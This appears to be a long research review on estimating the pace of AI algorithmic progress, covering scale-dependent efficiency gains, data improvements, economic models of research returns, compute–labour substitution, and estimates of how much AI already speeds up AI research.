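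A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* made the fair objection that Ho and colleagues' data include models from different years trained with similar amounts of compute, so the equation should have found no progress if the later ones were no better. But compute and date rose together so closely in the data that the equation has trouble separating their effects.

The MIT study may even understate scale dependence, because it treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one paper that found a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the saving grows with compute.

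### The rate with compute held fixed

Forethought used the MIT paper's earlier figures to estimate how much efficiency would have risen without the growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7. A gain of six orders of magnitude would take 11.6 years at the faster rate and 21.6 years at the slower one.

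Even the slower rate overstates how fast a laboratory with frozen hardware would progress, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers. In the 2026 version of the MIT figures, the improvements other than transformers and the Chinchilla correction amount to a 2.6-fold gain over six years, or 17% a year. At that pace, six orders of magnitude would take 87 years. Including the Chinchilla correction shortens that to 37 years.

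Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make a forecaster more optimistic. Perhaps each new level of compute opens up a new set of possible inventions. The set at 10²⁷ operations could then be much richer than the one researchers explored at 10²², and the past would be a poor guide to it. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a botched version might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, which researchers could hardly have missed.

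A laboratory that could not add hardware could still find the inventions that help at its present scale, but not the next set, which become available only at a larger scale. It would also have trouble recognizing an idea that works well only in training runs too large for its hardware.

### Data and the other sources of progress

The MIT experiments leave out a lot, including most work on data and everything after 2023. Steven Byrnes tried to cover the rest in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes has no experience training language models, and rewrote much of the essay in February 2026 after readers criticised it.

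Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and choosing its settings well, improvements to the core algorithm have probably saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Techniques for handling long documents also matter, but Byrnes could not quantify their effect. Engineering that gets more work out of each chip can save a great deal at first, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. Other gains come from better data, including examples written by paid experts and distillation from stronger models. Some changes, such as teaching models to reason at length or to handle images, are hard to express as efficiency gains.

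Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, the core algorithm for 5 and engineering for 2.5. Without the hardware, that leaves a 100-fold gain in seven years, or 1.9 times a year, which happens to match Forethought's fixed-compute rate. Byrnes did not measure these factors, so the split shows only that the account is possible.

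Byrnes also doubts Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. A reader pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and had not applied it to all seven years. Some of the fourfold gain may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% until its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more chips, used as well as before.

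Other readers thought Byrnes had missed too much. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT team never tested, including a training method called Muon, which the reader estimated gives about a twofold gain on its own. Someone from the MIT side replied that these techniques were important, but that the paper was meant to explain Ho and colleagues' figures, which stop in 2023. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but the gains of the last three years remain largely unexplained.

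Another reader argued that training models to reason does count as efficiency, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. Byrnes replied that this training could not have produced the trend Ho and colleagues found, since they measured how well models predict text. Both points seem right, so the best-known historical rate leaves out one of the largest recent sources of progress.

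Beren Millidge makes the strongest claim for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge thinks even the recent success of reinforcement learning was partly due to data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successful attempts, so models first had to get good enough from their earlier training to succeed some of the time.

Patel and Han tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44, but changing both together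 gave only about 15, or 1.57 per year.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. Most of their collections also came from the same scrape of the web, and filtering it repeatedly can only help so much. Gains from data might therefore shrink with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows.

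According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, models improved during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Data helps explain this improvement, which scale dependence can't. If growing compute were behind nearly all of the progress, the models should have stalled.

### Measuring down and measuring up

Most efficiency figures are backward-looking, measuring how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measuring "down" and the forward-looking alternative measuring "up". They argue that measuring up could give a far larger figure, because an algorithm may scale badly to a new kind of ability, as in their chess example. If so, a forecast based on measuring down would put superintelligence too far in the future.

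Tom Davidson's model of AI progress allows for this by doubling the returns to research estimated from efficiency data. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a factor of two is too small, but they have no measurement of their own and say the disagreement is mostly a matter of intuition.

Eth and Davidson make the related point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that most of AI's recent economic value has come from doing things earlier systems couldn't do, rather than from doing old things more cheaply. But it is hard to say how much progress there was between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a good interface.

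The two invented curves show when Kokotajlo and Lifland would be right. The new design needs only 4.6 × 10¹⁶ operations to match an old model trained with 10¹⁸, a 22-fold saving. To match a new model trained with 10¹⁸ operations, the old design needs 10²⁰, or 100 times more. Measuring up therefore gives nearly five times the figure that measuring down does. With the exponents from the MIT study, the two measurements differ roughly tenfold at 2023's scale. If the old design stopped improving, like the chess champion, there would be no limit to the difference between them.

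So efficiency figures can understate the value of a new invention. But with compute fixed at 10¹⁸, the new design gives the same 100-fold gain next year as it does this year, so the laboratory needs another invention to make further gains.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone forecasting superintelligence starts from today's algorithms, so a growing lead over LSTMs doesn't help them.

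Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipate the objection that algorithmic progress mostly consists of adapting to larger scales. They reply that AI models have kept getting better for a fixed amount of compute, though they concede that some of this improvement comes from distillation.

In rough notes titled *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland estimated efficiency gains in both directions. Measured down, efficiency usually improved by 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on general tests, and by more than 10 times a year in mathematics and coding. Measured up, it improved by about 4 times a year, based on comparisons of successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models trained with similar compute. The evidence for the upward rate is thin, since one comparison showed almost a fourfold gain in seven months and two others showed little improvement over three months. The upward rate is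 therefore not clearly higher than the downward one. But the newer models were only slightly better than their predecessors, so these comparisons can't show what happens when an entirely new ability appears.

Lifland settled on an overall estimate of 4x a year, then raised it to 6.3x to allow for inventions whose benefits grow with scale. The adjustment makes sense if compute keeps growing, as Lifland expected, but a forecast that assumes fixed compute should leave it out.

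### Extrapolating from two inventions

If a few large inventions produced most of the gains, a smooth trend line is misleading even when its average slope is right. Someone measuring progress at fixed compute from 2018 to 2021 would have missed both the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and might have concluded that algorithms had almost stopped improving. Starting in 2017 would have given a very different answer.

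The size of the next inventions also matters, because covering six orders of magnitude would take two or three as valuable as the transformer was at 2023's scale, but ten or eleven as valuable as the Chinchilla correction.

Two large inventions in eleven years give only a rough estimate of how often they arrive. If they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 18 months to one every 45 years. Even if the true average is exactly two per eleven years, a given decade has a 16% chance of no large inventions and an 11% chance of four or more. A human-only forecast needs error bars at least this wide on the part of progress that comes from large inventions, though improvements in data may be steadier.

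Freezing the hardware would probably lower the rate too. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake hardly mattered in smaller training runs, and partly because finding it required a series of very large ones.

Training models to reason may be a third large invention. Forethought thinks its benefits probably grow with scale, because a small model rarely solves a hard problem and so has few successes to learn from. Nobody has yet worked out how much compute this training saves at different scales.

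## What happens to the trend if researchers and computing power stop growing?

The fixed-compute rates discussed so far hold the size of a training run constant, but the number of researchers and the number of chips available for their experiments both kept rising. A human-only forecast with frozen resources has to exclude the effect of that growth too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. These headcounts are only a rough guide to the number of researchers, because they include sales and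 operations staff. Much of the hardware runs experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models.

The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a period when the field's inputs were also growing about threefold a year. If each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the one before, and research effort triples every year, then efficiency also triples every year and the trend looks steady. If effort then stops growing, the next three triplings take three, nine and 27 years.

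In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of growth in which new ideas can become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this idea on several industries and on the American economy as a whole, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Between 1948 and 2014, American research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or almost thirtyfold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or 2.5-fold in total.

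### The growth model

Jones's model has the same form as the equation in the first section, with all research input, L, in place of experiment compute alone. Written as a percentage growth rate, it is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

For now, L means researchers and their equipment together. A is again algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, people partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its research input to double its rate of progress.

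The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team that has made its algorithms 100 times more efficient improves them at a tenth of the original percentage rate.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If g_A and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency and research input, this means

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_L

The ratio λ ÷ β is called r, the returns to research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort. In the American economy, r is about 0.3.

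### What happens when effort stops growing

Now hold L constant. Everything on the right side except A^(−β) is then a fixed number, g₀, which is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Measure efficiency relative to that moment, so that A(0) = 1. The equation becomes

dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A^(1−β) and integrating gives (A^β − 1) ÷ β = g₀ × t, and so

A(t) = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

As β approaches zero, this turns into ordinary exponential growth. For any larger β, efficiency keeps rising forever but at a falling percentage rate. The time needed for a gain of G is

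t = (G^β − 1) ÷ (β·g₀)

If a laboratory's algorithms are improving threefold a year when its resources stop growing, the initial growth rate g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.10. With β at 0.5, a 1,000-fold improvement would then take (√1,000 − 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1.10), or about 56 years. It would take 6.3 years if the algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

Most of the slowdown happens early. After one year the laboratory has a 2.4-fold gain instead of a threefold one, a shortfall it might attribute to bad luck. After five years the gain is 14-fold instead of 243-fold, and after ten years it is 42-fold instead of 59,000-fold. By then the laboratory's algorithms are improving by only 18% a year.

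The answer depends enormously on β.

| β | Years for a 1,000-fold gain | Years for a gain of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight trend) | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 1,800 |
| 0.75 | 215 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 909 | 910,000 |

In the first section, where researchers and computing power kept growing, doubling the distance to superintelligence doubled the wait. If they stop growing and β = 0.5, doubling the distance from three OOMs to six multiplies the wait by more than 30. An error in the estimated distance therefore changes the forecast far more when growth stops.

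These waits are long because a field that has grown quickly has done most of its work recently, so its cumulative effort doubles quickly while hiring continues but very slowly once hiring stops. Suppose λ is 1, so that r is 2 in the 56-year example. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings of efficiency, which takes five doublings of cumulative effort, so the laboratory must bring all the work ever done up to about 32 times its present total. If a field with r = 2 has tripled its efficiency every year, its effort must have grown 1.73-fold a year, and at that pace all its past work adds up to only 1.8 years of work at the current level. Doing another 31 times as much takes 56 years.

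Knowing r alone is also not enough to determine the human-only time. If λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.5 in another, r is 1 in both. When research input triples every year, efficiency also triples every year in both fields, so their records would be indistinguishable. After a freeze, however, the first field needs 909 years for a 1,000-fold gain, while the second needs 56. The extra researchers in the second field were mostly getting in each other's way, so it loses less when it stops hiring.

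### Estimates from other kinds of software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is the main attempt to measure these exponents in software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteer developers test every proposed change. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of the program's playing strength into efficiency gains, and used the number of tests run per day as the research input. They estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

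For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over many years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject. To estimate the exponents, they started from a deliberately vague guess and updated it using that single rate. The table gives their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the result of putting each median β into the frozen-laboratory formula, still starting from threefold growth.

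| Field | r | β | Years for a 1,000-fold gain after a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 49 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 0.99 (0.22–4.1) | 830 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.02 (0.21–3.9) | 1,040 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 0.65 (0.14–2.9) | 120 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.29 (0.25–5.0) | 5,200 |

The last column is very unreliable outside chess. Erdil and colleagues' starting guess for β had a median of 1, and the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning barely moved from it. The data narrowed the range but gave little evidence of where β lies within it. For computer vision, the two ends of the 90% interval for β give waits of 15 years and about 300 billion years.

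More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, any number of pairs of λ and β fit equally well, and the data determine only their ratio. The American productivity series has 66 usable yearly observations, but effort and productivity rise so closely together that the series is only about as useful as three observations for separating the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, from those data alone, that research effort had no effect on productivity. Forecasting the effect of a freeze requires data from a field where effort has both risen and fallen, and AI has had no such period since the deep-learning boom began.

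Chess is the exception because its testing effort fluctuated. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because its data is better. Still, a chess program is small and has a clear goal, and the one studied improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network, an idea from outside the project.

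Deciding what counts as effort is difficult in every field. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. A narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, which makes the returns to effort look lower.

### Estimates for language models

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated r for modern AI by starting with an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

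The starting value of r is 1.4. They raise it by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, which multiply the gains from better training. They think another factor of two is plausible for new capabilities. Their resulting range is roughly 1 to 4. As a rough check, they divide the 28% annual improvement in the median algorithm across computer science by the programming workforce's growth of about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating that figure with great caution.

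They then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stops growing, which would leave researchers with fewer experiments and no new scales of hardware to explore. None of these adjustments is based on a measurement, and the upward ones together can affect the result more than the original data does.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r in two more direct ways. When they measured research input by counting published papers on language models, the 90% interval for r was entirely above 1. But this count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers and came largely from computer vision. So they also estimated research input at OpenAI from its staff and compute, giving compute a weight of two thirds because it made up about that share of research spending. By this measure, research input grew at a continuous rate of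 about 1.15 a year and efficiency grew at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does a similar calculation with rounder numbers and gets 1.

Both calculations divide one growth rate by another, which is valid only if both rates have been steady for a long time. In chess, the same shortcut gives 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. Epoch AI's 2026 review argues that some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, Ho and Whitfill's method gives an r of 2.

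Counting only OpenAI's resources also biases the estimate of r downward. The company benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r.

The model may also become unreliable if research input stops growing. Jones designed it for whole economies, where research input grows by a few per cent a year. Economists haven't tested it on anything close to a drop from threefold growth to none.

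### Why r matters more once AI does the research

Most of this work on r addresses a different question, whether AI progress would speed up or slow down if AI did the research. Better algorithms don't increase the number of human researchers, but they can increase the number of AI researchers, because a laboratory whose models become twice as efficient to run can run twice as many on the same chips.

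Research input then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows, though more gently than with a fixed human staff.

If research input rises with efficiency, the 1,000-fold gain in the earlier example takes 1.8 years instead of 56. This calculation keeps β at 0.5, λ at 1 and initial growth at threefold a year. With λ at 0.4, close to the chess estimate, r is 0.8 and progress slows down, but the gain still takes only nine years. Both figures assume that AI can do every part of the research and that a shortage of experiments never holds it back.

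According to Eth and Davidson, each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the last if r is 0.7. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, until the software approaches some physical limit. They put the chance of an accelerating feedback loop with fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

If human research inputs stay fixed, progress doesn't accelerate for any positive β, however high r is. Acceleration would require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. A high r can therefore go with a very long human-only time and a very short AI-assisted one. This is one reason to be suspicious of a forecast that estimates the two times separately without listing the exponents used for each.

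### Experiment compute as a second input

So far, L has included both researchers and equipment. Separating them matters because a policy or shortage could stop one from growing but not the other.

Ho and Whitfill's weights imply the following research input, where K is experiment compute and L now means only people:

research input = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. Adding researchers always helps, but it helps less than it would if compute grew too. At OpenAI's growth rates, compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in research input and staff for one quarter. If staff stopped growing but compute kept growing, efficiency would eventually improve 2.3 times a year. If compute stopped growing but staff kept growing 2.3-fold a year, efficiency would improve only 1.3 times a year in the long run. No company could hire at that rate for long, since its staff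 would multiply by almost 5,000 in ten years.

The same weights make it harder for AI researchers to start a feedback loop with fixed hardware, because adding AI workers increases only the labour part of the input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three when they consider such a loop, which brings every estimate below 1.

The Cobb–Douglas form fixes in advance how easily people can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one holds back research.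 Cobb–Douglas assumes that σ is exactly 1.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ in two ways.

The baseline version counts all research compute alike, so a company with ten times as much can do ten times as much experimenting, regardless of how large its best models are. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies shifted their spending toward it, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

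The alternative version counts only experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of one such run, adjusted for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Each experiment therefore becomes more expensive as the models grow. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that their researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

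The same data therefore imply either that people can easily replace compute or that they cannot replace it at all, depending on whether the equation includes the size of the training runs. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The baseline, which leaves out training-run size, uses better data, but if it were correct, adding that variable should not have reversed the result.

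Neither estimate is solid. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it fits so closely. The 10% figure for OpenAI's final training runs in the same year suggests a very different split, although the two sources may define training differently. A different constant ratio would leave σ unchanged, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements instead of substitutes.

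If a laboratory freezes both its staff and its hardware, σ has no effect, because neither input is changing. If it freezes only its hardware, σ matters a great deal. The laboratory could keep making progress by hiring in the baseline version, but hiring would achieve almost nothing in the frontier-experiments version. AI 2027's ambiguity about whether the human staff grows is therefore important in the baseline version but nearly irrelevant in the frontier-experiments version.

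The frontier-experiments version also gives a reason to think a freeze would slow progress less than the growth figures suggest. If research compute and the size of training runs grew at the same pace, the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant, and algorithms improved anyway. On this view, the growth in compute mostly went into bigger experiments, and stopping the growth of both would leave the number of experiments unchanged. But Whitfill and Wu assumed the ratio that keeps this number constant, so their data can't confirm that it was.

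Intermediate values of σ are also possible. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83, which makes labour and compute mild complements. With compute fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. That limit is so high that it would hardly constrain a company deciding whether to double its staff, but it would eventually stop a feedback loop.

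Experiments on the research process could settle some of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would be expensive at the scale of a leading laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes the much cheaper substitute of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

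## Does the recent record still measure human research?

Besides growth in staff and hardware, a forecaster has to allow for the research that AI now does, which inflates any estimate of the human pace based on 2026. An estimate based on 2023 avoids that problem but leaves out training models to reason at length, which developers only began in late 2024. People invented that kind of training, so a human baseline ought to include it.

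### Progress sped up before AI could help much

Epoch AI rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the one in its *Rosetta Stone* study. The best score on the index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Growth in time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

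Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

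AI assistance is a poor explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers believed AI made them about 20% faster when it made them about 20% slower. Those developers did not work at AI companies and were new to the tools, but the result makes a large benefit a year earlier hard to believe. The 2024 acceleration therefore came mostly from human work.

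The faster growth in time horizons may also have been a one-off. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which used little compute at first, so developers could multiply that compute quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons grow tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. The slowdown had not come by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. But AI was helping with the research by then, which could have hidden a fading boost from reinforcement learning.

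### How much AI adds

Estimates of AI's contribution in 2026 run from 1.15 times to 12 times, mainly because they measure different things.

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (April 2026) guessed that AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would have, but thought overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the research staff's work, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from bigger training runs and spending on data.

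Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 is the speedup engineers would need from elsewhere before they would happily give up AI. If asked how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, they might say three to 20 times. That would overstate the benefit, because people now spend more time on tasks that AI does well, including some that were not worth doing before.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa used the figure to estimate the gain in researchers' output, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the same Cobb–Douglas form that economists apply to staff and compute, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or 2.83. The multiplier falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI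 speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to about two if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. To convert a gain in researchers' labour into a gain in research speed, Kwa used a rule from Greenblatt that raises the labour gain to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research only 1.77 times faster, because AI has not increased the number of chips researchers have.

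Surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that they were doing everything four times faster. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

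### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment measures how fast the models improve, not how busy or productive the staff feel. It mainly uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

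The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Adding models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sees two possible explanations. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth.

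METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it was much less sure how much of it AI had caused. Its guess of about 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, and it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Outsiders cannot check METR's guess because Anthropic redacted confidential details. According to METR, the company said it did this to avoid speeding up its competitors.

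The 80% figure lets us estimate the pace of human research without AI. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and people alone would be progressing at 1.2. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a forecaster who takes the present pace as human will underestimate the time people would need on their own by 40%. If the present pace is really 1.4 times the earlier one, the human pace is 1.08 and the underestimate is 23%.

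Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much AI has increased research labour. If the size of training runs grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster for overall progress to double. If staff and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, and Cotra, allowing for uncertainty, gives a range of four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times for October 2026. Some Anthropic staff gave figures as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought.

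| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April | Engineering | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt | April | All AI progress | 1.15–1.2 |
| Anthropic staff survey | March | Self-reported output | 4 |
| Kwa | July | Researchers' output | 2.5 |
| Kwa | July | Research, including experiments | 1.77 |
| METR | October | Anthropic's progress, from all causes | 2 (1.3–3) |
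| Cotra | October | Researchers' work, inferred from METR's result | 10 |

Greenblatt's and Cotra's figures differ less than they appear to. Greenblatt and Cotra both assume that a large gain for researchers becomes a modest one for overall progress. If algorithms supply 70% of progress, Kwa's 1.77 implies that overall AI progress was about 1.5 times faster in July, which lies between Greenblatt's estimate for April and METR's for October. The models improved a lot over those months, so AI's contribution may have grown that quickly. But the three estimates come from different methods, so they don't form a reliable trend.

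### AI still does badly at inventing methods

AI can speed up research without coming up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The human technique has a model teach itself from its past mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

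One technique is a small sample, and the test required models to work alone, which is not how companies use them. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI at Anthropic had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. Kwa quotes Anthropic's description in April of the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". People probably still supply most of the important ideas, and AI lets them test those ideas sooner.

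It is hard to recover the human rate by subtracting AI's contribution from the recent record. If a researcher had an idea in 2026 and AI ran the experiments in a week instead of a month, the discovery still belongs in a human-only record, but at a later date. Removing AI's effect would mean delaying many discoveries by different amounts, and nobody has the data to do that.

### The loss curves

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, going back several years. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the test text. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability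 of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

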